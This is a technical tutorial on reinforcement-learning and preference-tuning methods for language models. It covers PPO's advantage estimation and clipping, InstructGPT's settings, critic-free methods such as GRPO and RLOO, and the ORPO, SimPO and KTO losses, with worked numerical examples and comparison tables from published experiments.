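$$\hat{A}_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The term $\delta_t$ compares the critic's predictions before and after one token, counting any reward received in between. No rewards remain after the last token, so $V(s_{T+1})=0$. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards, but language-model training commonly sets it to 1, which means no discount. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight later terms get in the sum.

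With $\lambda=0$, only $\delta_t$ remains, so the estimate has little noise but is biased by errors in the critic. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the sum of the remaining rewards minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is right on average even with a bad critic, but it is noisy because it depends on everything the policy writes afterwards.

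If $\lambda=1$ and the critic's prediction at the start of response A is 1.5, the first token has an advantage of 0.4, because the remaining reward is 1.9. By the sixth token, the remaining reward is 1.95. If the prediction has risen to 2.05, that token has an advantage of −0.1, even though it belongs to the same good response.

On long responses, even a $\lambda$ slightly below 1 can nearly eliminate the final score's direct effect on early tokens. The score reaches the first token with a direct weight of $\lambda^{T-1}$. At $\lambda=0.95$ that is 0.63 for ten tokens and less than $10^{-22}$ for a thousand, so early tokens depend on the critic for information about the final score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that research on VC-PPO, a variant of PPO, traced critic failures to this decay and to the practice of initializing the critic from the reward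 model's weights, as InstructGPT did. A reward model is trained to score finished responses, so its output halfway through one may not predict the final score.

Training the critic is ordinary regression. After each batch, the optimiser reduces the squared difference between $V(s_t)$ and the return, the reward that actually followed. A poor initial critic can push the policy in the wrong direction before the critic improves, so some developers train it first. *T1* (2026), which uses PPO for long tasks in a computer terminal, runs one epoch of training and keeps only the critic from it. In the main run, the critic's learning rate is 15 times the policy's. In tests with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising this ratio from 10 to 20 increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting a constant).

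### The clipped update

Generating text is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy has changed and no longer matches the one that wrote them. PPO tracks the change at each token with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The denominator, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is a snapshot of the policy from when it generated the batch. PPO takes a new snapshot for every batch and compares the policy with it to limit the size of a single update. The snapshot is easy to confuse with the reference model, which normally stays fixed throughout training and is compared with the policy to limit total drift.

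PPO then maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. The clip range $\epsilon$ is commonly 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

The first token of response A has an advantage of 0.4. If a few gradient steps raise its ratio to 1.3, the unclipped product is $1.3\times0.4=0.52$ and the clipped one is $1.2\times0.4=0.48$, so the minimum is 0.48. Raising the token's probability further would leave the objective at 0.48, so the token's gradient is zero and it no longer contributes to the policy update.

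| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Pushes it up |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Pushes it up |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | Pushes it down |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | None |

The formula takes a minimum so that PPO can still correct the policy when it has moved the wrong way, as in the rows with a ratio of 0.7 and an advantage of 0.4, or a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of −0.4. Clipping alone would remove the gradient in these rows, but the minimum selects the unclipped product, which keeps it.

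According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), the cap removes a token's incentive to move further. But updates from other tokens can still push its ratio above 1.2, because all tokens share the same weights.

In Schulman and colleagues' original tests on simulated robots, the width of the clipping range mattered somewhat. Ranges of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. When they replaced the clip with a KL penalty against the snapshot, the best version scored 0.74. These results explain why 0.2 became the default, but they are weaker support for using it with language models because they come from small networks moving robot limbs.

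Once all the steps on a batch are done, the updated policy becomes the new snapshot and writes the next batch.

### InstructGPT's run

In InstructGPT's PPO stage, the policy generated 256,000 responses in 500 batches of 512, about eight responses for each of the 31,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight minibatches and trained on each one once. On the first minibatch of each batch, the policy still equals the snapshot and every ratio is 1, so clipping can affect only the other seven.

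To limit the drop in public test scores, the team also alternated PPO's gradients with ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, a step that many later descriptions omit. They used eight pretraining examples for every response and gave that loss a weight of 27.8. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they tried a stronger KL penalty instead, with the pretrained model as the reference. They raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the scores did not fully recover and the reward fell sharply.

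Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and PPO.

The settings that Xu and colleagues chose two years later were similar, apart from a KL coefficient five times as large:

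| Setting | Ouyang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 1 | 1 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Minibatches per batch | 8 | 4 |
| Critic's learning rate | 0.000009, or 0.000005 for the largest policy | 0.000005 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1 |
| Longest response | About 1,000 tokens | 256 tokens for dialogue, 1,024 for code |

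### Which settings decide success

PPO has a reputation for being fragile, and Xu and colleagues' 2024 experiments show how much of this a few settings can explain. They started from a plain version with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another. The coding tests used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels, and the figures are the share of problems solved with five attempts. The dialogue test used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and HH-RLHF, and a separate reward model, not used in training, scored the responses.

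| Version | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 0.532 |
| Plain PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalisation | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 0.716 |
| + large batch | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.716 |
| + moving-average reference model | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 0.718 |

On the introductory problems, plain PPO more than halved the SFT model's performance. Advantage normalisation, which shifts and rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, recovered nearly all of the drop. PPO clearly beat SFT only with the larger batch. On dialogue, plain PPO achieved 94% of the total improvement, and the three changes together added only 0.012. Someone who tuned PPO on dialogue alone could reasonably conclude that these settings hardly matter.

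The type of reward probably explains much of the contrast. A reward model gives every dialogue response a different score, so even a small batch contains useful comparisons. A program either passes or fails, and if the policy solves 1% of problems, a batch of 64 attempts will contain no success about half the time, compared with about 0.6% of the time for a batch of 512. But the tasks also used different models, so the experiment cannot isolate the reward as the cause.

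For the third change, Xu and colleagues let the reference model's weights follow a slow moving average of the policy's instead of keeping them frozen. They argue that a policy learning a hard task has to move a long way, and a fixed reference would hold it back. They credit the technique to InstructGPT, but Ouyang and colleagues describe averaging weights, not a moving reference, and computed their KL penalty against the SFT model. A moving reference also weakens the protection the penalty provides. That seems a good trade when a program checks the answers, but a riskier one when the policy can earn reward by exploiting errors in a reward model. On dialogue, the gain was only 0.002.

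Each row of the table builds on the one before, so the gains depend partly on the order of the changes. A large batch might have helped more or less without normalisation.

Xu and colleagues also varied $\beta$. On dialogue, values of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 gave scores of 0.705, 0.720 and 0.718, but 0.2 cut the score to 0.629, which is worse than having no penalty. On APPS, with a smaller model, the average stayed between 13.0% and 15.1% across the same four values and was lowest with no penalty. The dialogue scores come from a reward model, which may not capture all the harm caused by drift from the reference model.

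### GRPO and the move away from critics

The critic is the most troublesome part of this procedure. It is typically as large as the policy, it needs its own learning rate and perhaps its own warm-up, and a bad one can make the updates worse. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, does without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes over the critic's role as the baseline:

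$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Every token in a response has the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but usually applies the KL penalty in a different place. PPO for language subtracts the penalty from the reward, while Lambert notes that standard GRPO puts it directly in the loss. He adds that developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt, since the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others in its group.

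Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2.0, 1.0 and 0. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.82, so GRPO gives the responses advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. It applies the advantage of 1.22 to all ten tokens of A, pushing up their probabilities, whereas PPO could give the sixth token a negative advantage.

When the group is used as a baseline and every response in it has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only the KL term. This is common with pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses contains no success about two times in three. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), on theorem proving, deals with this by storing responses with non-zero advantages and updating the policy only when there are enough for a full batch. It describes the approach as similar to dynamic sampling, a technique from the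 GRPO variant DAPO.

GRPO has the opposite problem when used with a reward model, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 give the same advantages as 2.0, 1.0 and 0, so differences that may be noise affect the policy as much as large ones. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, giving advantages of 0.01, 0 and −0.01 for the first group. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses Dr. GRPO in its experiments with continuous rewards because the division can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

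RLOO, another critic-free method, subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. For A, this gives $2.0-0.5=1.5$. The RLOO advantage is always $G/(G-1)$ times the Dr. GRPO advantage, so the two differ only in scale when all groups have the same size. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), also critic-free, replaces the arithmetic mean in GRPO's objective with a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

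Practice changed quickly. Wei and colleagues date the shift to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek trained with GRPO and released in early 2025. Since then, they write, open-source developers have "largely abandoned critics", citing their memory use, added code complexity and unreliable value estimates. *Le Critique* (2026) describes the same shift and adds that critic-free methods often perform better when the critic fits poorly. Reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, drove most of the shift, but GRPO also works with human preferences. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that reinforcement learning with GRPO brought the model closer to human preferences and raised its benchmark scores.

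A team that plans to run PPO in late 2026 will therefore often run GRPO or a related method instead. The reward model, sampling, clipping and reference model carry over from PPO, and most of the advice about them still applies.

### Where a critic still helps

Several papers from 2026 argue that developers gave up on critics too readily. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that methods with a critic learn more from the same number of responses. Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They conclude that whether PPO or a method without a critic works better depends on the batch size, how heavily PPO relies on its critic and how complex the task is.

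On mathematics problems with a three-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. In the second of the language tasks, a model had up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens to complete a job in a computer terminal. PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points on this task at batches of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048.

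Their explanation is that the critic trades noise for bias. They approximate how well a batch's gradient lines up with the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the alignment that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic lowers $\nu$, but its errors also lower $c$. Take invented values of $c=0.80$ and $\nu=100$ for PPO and $c=0.95$ and $\nu=1{,}000$ for GRPO. With 100 responses, PPO reaches 0.57 and GRPO 0.29. With 10,000, PPO reaches 0.80 and GRPO 0.91, and the lines cross at about 2,100. Longer tasks raise the noise and so move the crossing point to larger batches. In a simulated running robot, GRPO's measured noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes grew from 5 steps to 200.

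The same explanation fits the results for different values of $\lambda$. Versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's intermediate predictions did worse than GRPO at large batches in six of seven settings, while versions that relied on them lightly mostly tied or stayed ahead.

Whether PPO saves computation also depends on scale. In the terminal task, PPO with 128 responses per batch matched GRPO with 512 in about a quarter of the GPU time (91 hours against 342). At 2,048 responses per batch, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less GPU time.

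These results probably overstate PPO's performance a little. The critics received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal task. Open-ended dialogue has no answer key to give a critic. The terminal results also come from one training run per configuration.

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) gives another reason to doubt how much a critic contributes. It finds that PPO critics can tell good responses from bad ones but fail to track how the expected reward changes within a response, a fault it calls value flattening. A critic is meant to assign credit to individual tokens, which GRPO cannot do, but a critic with this fault provides little more than a baseline for the whole response. A group average provides that without a second network.

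Wei and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on human preferences. The nearest case is their mathematics task, which has one turn and a single reward at the end. On that task, PPO that relied lightly on its critic lost its advantage somewhere between 256 and 1,024 responses per batch, a range that includes InstructGPT's batch size of 512. For ordinary dialogue at that size or above, GRPO or RLOO looks like the better starting point. A critic becomes worth using when responses are long, expensive to generate or few.

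## Running ORPO

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO after finding that training OPT-350M only on chosen replies also made the rejected replies more likely. In its original form, ORPO preference-tunes a pretrained model directly, without training a reward model or critic.

### The loss

At each step, the policy assigns probabilities to both responses in a pair. ORPO averages the log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, so that long responses aren't at a disadvantage, and turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1:

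$$P(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds are $P/(1-P)$, and the preference term compares the odds of the two responses:

$$z=\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)}-\log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log P(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma(z)$$

The $-\log P(y_w)$ term is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens instead of summed. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the preference term counts.

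For the pair from the worked example in which people preferred A to B:

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| $P$ | 0.449 | 0.549 |
| Log odds | −0.203 | 0.196 |

The log odds ratio $z$ is −0.399, so the preference term is $-\log\sigma(-0.399)=0.913$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the total loss is $0.8+0.0913=0.891$.

The preference term would be 0.693 if the two responses were equally likely, so ORPO treats this pair as wrongly ordered, even though DPO's loss on it had improved.

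The averaging also makes the odds differ noticeably from the probability. The probability of the whole of response A is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003. At values that small, 1 minus the probability is almost exactly 1, so the odds almost equal the probability, and an odds ratio computed on whole responses would be nearly the same as an ordinary probability ratio. Hong and colleagues say that odds of $k$ mean the model is $k$ times as likely to generate a response as not to, but this is only an analogy, because the averaged $P$ is not the probability of generating the response.

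### What each training step does

The log odds are $\log P-\log(1-P)$. Their derivative with respect to $\log P$ is $1+P/(1-P)$, which simplifies to $1/(1-P)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. Together these give the gradient of the preference term:

$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(z)\big]=-\sigma(-z)\left[\frac{\nabla\log P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)}-\frac{\nabla\log P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right]$$

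Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The gradient printed in the ORPO paper lacks the leading minus sign because the first line of the appendix derivation drops the minus sign from the loss. Code that differentiates the loss automatically is unaffected, but anyone who implemented the printed gradient by hand would train the policy to prefer rejected responses.

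As in DPO, pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get more weight, here through the factor $\sigma(-z)$. This factor is 0.60 for A and B, and would be 0.02 at $z=4$.

The factor $1/(1-P)$ amplifies the gradient when a response's likelihood $P$ is high, not when it is low, as Hong and colleagues write. It is 1.1 at $P=0.1$, 2 at $P=0.5$ and 10 at $P=0.9$. ORPO therefore pushes down hardest on rejected responses to which the policy already assigns high likelihood, which is where a penalty is most useful. The overall gradient grows less than this factor does, because the gradient of $\log P$ shrinks as the policy's probability for each token approaches 1. For a one-token response, the two effects cancel exactly in the gradient with respect to that token's own score.

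With $\lambda=0.1$, the preference term is small compared with the SFT term. In the example, the SFT term pushes $\log P$ of A up with a weight of 1. The preference term adds 0.109 to that weight and pushes $\log P$ of B down with a weight of 0.133.

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio over a plain probability ratio because it lowers the rejected response's probability less for the same log ratio $z$. If the chosen response stays at $P=0.6$, reaching $z=2$ requires the rejected response to fall to 0.17 with the odds ratio, but to 0.08 with the probability ratio. When they tried the probability ratio on UltraFeedback, the log-probability of rejected responses quickly dropped below −4. With the odds ratio, it dropped that far only after the model had begun to overfit.

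### Choosing the weight

The right value of $\lambda$ is not fully settled. When Hong and colleagues repeated their experiment on OPT-350M with $\lambda=1$, they got the result they wanted, as the chosen responses became about as likely as under SFT and the rejected ones became less likely. On Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback, the same value made both less likely, although the gap between them widened. With $\lambda=0.5$, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

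With the penalty's weight set to 0.1, the value used for the paper's best-known models, the probability of the rejected responses did not fall. It stayed close to that of the chosen responses, and the loss improved mainly because the chosen responses became more likely. At this setting, the penalty was too weak to reverse the problem that had motivated it.

The ORPO paper also compared $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. The model trained with $\lambda=1$ did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning but better on humanities, science and role play. MT-Bench has only 80 questions in eight categories, so each of these differences is based on about ten questions.

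*ORPO-Distill* (2025), which trains small models on the reasoning of larger ones, uses $\lambda=1$ to teach the student model to reject incorrect reasoning firmly. A sensible search would cover values from 0.1 to 1, with the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses tracked separately, since the total loss can fall while both responses become less likely.

### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues trained OPT models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then Phi-2 (2.7 billion), Llama-2 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They used a learning rate of 0.000008. They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral.

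The best model in the ORPO paper, Mistral-ORPO-β, won 12.20% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT and then DPO, won 10.99%. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gap is too small to show which model is better, but ORPO matched a two-stage pipeline while training only on UltraFeedback. Both scores are now dated. By September 2024, six months after ORPO appeared, a nine-billion-parameter model trained with a later method, SimPO, had reached 65.9% on the same measure.

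For the OPT models, the judge was a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won.

| Model | HH-RLHF: against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO | UltraFeedback: against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| OPT-350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
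| OPT-1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

ORPO's win rate against DPO on HH-RLHF rose from 41.7% to 70.9% as the models grew, and Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that ORPO scales better. The trend was much weaker on UltraFeedback. The DPO runs may also have been poor, because they used a learning rate of 0.000005 at every model size, though DPO's early successes had depended on a lower one. Larger models often need lower learning rates, so the fixed rate could have produced some of the trend. When the team trained Llama-2 with SFT and DPO in the same way, its outputs "could not be evaluated". The team read this as support for ORPO, but it looks more like a failed run.

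PPO was an even weaker baseline. All three policies were trained against a 350-million-parameter reward model with a single fixed configuration. The batch size was 64, and the discount $\gamma$ was 0.99 instead of the usual 1. Over 512 tokens, the longest response allowed, that discount reduces the final score's weight at the first token to 0.6%. On UltraFeedback at 350 million parameters, ORPO beat PPO more often than it beat plain SFT (85.8% against 80.5%), which suggests that PPO had made the SFT model worse. These results don't show how ORPO compares with a well-run PPO pipeline.

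The team also sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar they were. For Phi-2, the average cosine similarity was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO, so ORPO's answers varied less. The difference for Llama-2 was only about 0.01.

### Whether one stage is enough

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether combining SFT and preference training actually helps. They began by rewriting the preference term. Since $\sigma(z)$ is the chosen response's odds divided by the sum of both odds, multiplying top and bottom by $(1-P_w)(1-P_l)$ gives

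$$\sigma(z)=\frac{P_w(1-P_l)}{P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)}$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are short for $P(y_w)$ and $P(y_l)$. Taking the negative logarithm,

$$-\log\sigma(z)=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

For A and B, the three parts are 0.800, 0.796 and −0.683, which add up to 0.913 as before. The first part, $-\log P_w$, is the SFT loss, so it has weight $1+\lambda$ in the full ORPO loss.

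This doesn't prove that the separate SFT term is redundant. When $P_l$ is close to zero, the bracket is close to $P_w$ and its logarithm cancels $-\log P_w$. The preference term therefore stops encouraging imitation once the rejected response is very unlikely, but the SFT term continues to encourage it. Experiments would have to show whether that extra imitation helps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions.

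| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Pretrained | Original ORPO | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| After SFT | Original ORPO | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| After SFT | ORPO's preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Adding an SFT stage to ORPO without changing its loss did not improve results. Also removing the SFT term from the loss raised the AlpacaEval score by more than ten points and brought ORPO level with DPO. The one-stage runs used one or two passes through the data to keep their training budget similar to that of the two-stage runs.

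The comparison may slightly disadvantage the original loss. Both runs that kept the SFT term did best at the highest learning rate the team tried for them, and the one-stage version also did best at the highest $\lambda$, so a wider search might have improved them. The $\lambda$ result still fits the main result, because raising $\lambda$ reduces the SFT term's relative weight.

Other teams' results support this. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) notes that ORPO, despite its built-in SFT term, did better from an SFT model than from a pretrained one. In *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), adding an SFT term to a length-normalised version of DPO lowered its AlpacaEval 2.0 score by 4.4 points. One pass of the original ORPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through later training stages, moved that model's score from 22.92% to 22.91%. *SimPO* reports a gain of 2.5 points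 on the same model after tuning ORPO's settings. In the narrower field of finding security flaws in code, *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) recommends a stronger SFT stage before DPO or ORPO but warns against one before GRPO, because a model that has overfitted to its examples explores less.

The extra SFT stage doesn't need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on fractions of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 conversations, before applying each preference loss. Most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with 5% to 10% of the data (roughly 10,000 to 21,000 conversations). Below 5%, DPO did better than ORPO, perhaps because its reference model limits how far a poorly prepared policy can drift.

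One-stage ORPO works, more than doubling the score of SFT alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it to teams that start from a pretrained model, have good preference data and want the simplest possible pipeline. The guide warns that the two loss terms can conflict, which makes problems harder to trace, and that there are few proven recipes for models of 70 billion parameters or more. A team that starts from an instruction-tuned model has little reason to keep the SFT term, because the model has already been through SFT.

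### Adding a temperature

Gorbatovski and colleagues made one more change. They multiplied the log odds ratio by a constant $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta z)$$

The original preference term has $\beta=1$. With a smaller value, training continues to separate pairs already in the right order. At $z=4$, the factor that weights a pair's gradient is 0.02 with $\beta=1$, 0.12 with $\beta=0.5$ and 0.31 with $\beta=0.2$. The whole gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, but the Adam optimiser, which they used, largely cancels changes in overall scale.

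Tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 3.5 points with Llama 3.1 8B. With a three-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, tuning raised the win rate by 7 points to about 90%, compared with 91% for DPO. A value that works for chat may be far off for another task. The best values were between 0.2 and 0.7 for summarising and instruction following, but 0.001 and 0.005 for mathematics with two Qwen 2.5 models.

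Unlike DPO's $\beta$, this $\beta$ does not come from a KL penalty. Only the small learning rate and short training run keep the policy near its starting point. The name can also cause mistakes, because some software libraries call ORPO's loss weight $\lambda$ "beta". Setting that option to 0.5 would change the preference term's weight and leave the temperature at 1.

The two ways of running ORPO use quite different settings:

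| | Original, one stage | Revised, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained | After SFT |
| Loss | SFT term plus $\lambda$ times preference term | Preference term with temperature $\beta$ |
| Main setting | $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.25 in the original work, 1 in the later test | $\beta$ of 0.2 to 0.7 for chat and summaries |
| Learning rate | 0.000006 to 0.00001 | 0.0000003 to 0.0000005 |

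Keeping the one-stage learning rate after moving to two stages would make it at least twelve times too high by these figures.

### SimPO, the other loss without a reference model

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) is the other well-known pairwise loss that does without a reference model. It has always assumed a separate SFT stage, and it compares average log-probabilities directly instead of turning them into odds:

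$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P(y_w)-\log P(y_l)]-\gamma\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ (not PPO's discount) sets how far the chosen response should score above the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5. For A and B, the expression in brackets is −0.2, so with $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1.4)=1.62$. Because the expression in brackets is negative, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order by SimPO's measure, as it does by ORPO's.

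Meng and colleagues wanted SimPO's training signal to match how the model generates text, which involves no reference model. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. Without averaging over tokens, SimPO's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Mistral 7B fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Removing the margin lowered the score less, to 16.8%. Meng and colleagues did not see training collapse with well-chosen settings, but they acknowledge that without a reference model the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates.

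Without its SFT term, ORPO closely resembles SimPO. Zhao and colleagues show that when the two responses have similar probabilities, ORPO's preference term is approximately SimPO's loss with no margin and a $\beta$ of $1/(1-P_l)$. For response B, this $\beta$ is 2.2, which is within the range Meng and colleagues recommend. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar Arena-Hard scores, 21.5% for SimPO and 20.9% for ORPO.

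## Running KTO

Unlike ORPO and SimPO, which drop the reference model but still need preference pairs, KTO keeps the reference model and learns from one labelled response at a time. Because KTO's loss doesn't compare a good response with a rejected one, it needs another standard for how probable the good response should become. Ethayarajh and colleagues took this standard from behavioural economics.

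### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss from some reference point $z_0$, such as the money they already have. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion), and each further dollar matters less the further they are from the reference point (diminishing sensitivity). For a gain or loss of size $g=|z-z_0|$, the usual formulas are

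$$v_{\text{gain}}=g^{\alpha},\qquad v_{\text{loss}}=-\lambda\,g^{\alpha}$$

In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments the median values were $\alpha=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$. With these numbers, winning \$200 is worth 1.84 times as much as winning \$100, and a person needs a chance of winning about \$250 to accept an equal chance of losing \$100. The full theory also covers how people misjudge probabilities, which KTO leaves out.

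In KTO, the outcome is a response's log-ratio instead of a sum of money. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$ because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Both curves flatten away from the reference point, but the power function keeps growing, while the logistic function levels off. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how soon it does so. The weights $\lambda_D$, for desirable responses, and $\lambda_U$, for undesirable ones, replace $\lambda$.

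KTO follows prospect theory less closely than its name suggests. The weights on desirable and undesirable responses are both 1 by default, which means no loss aversion, and the recommended settings give gains more weight than losses. The weights also depend on a response's label rather than on whether it falls above or below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly judge text differently from money. The case for the loss function therefore rests more on experiments than on psychology.

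### The loss and its reference point

With $h(y)$ as the log-ratio, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over the policy's own responses. The loss is low when a desirable response has a log-ratio above $z_0$, or an undesirable response has one below it. DPO uses the rejected response's log-ratio in place of $z_0$.

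Measuring the KL divergence properly would mean sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead uses the microbatch, the group of examples that a device processes at once. It matches each prompt with the next example's response, and the last prompt with the first response, then averages the log-ratios:

$$\hat z_0=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\Big),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

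If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.3, then $\hat z_0$ is their average, 0.2, for all four examples. If the average is negative, $\hat z_0$ is zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

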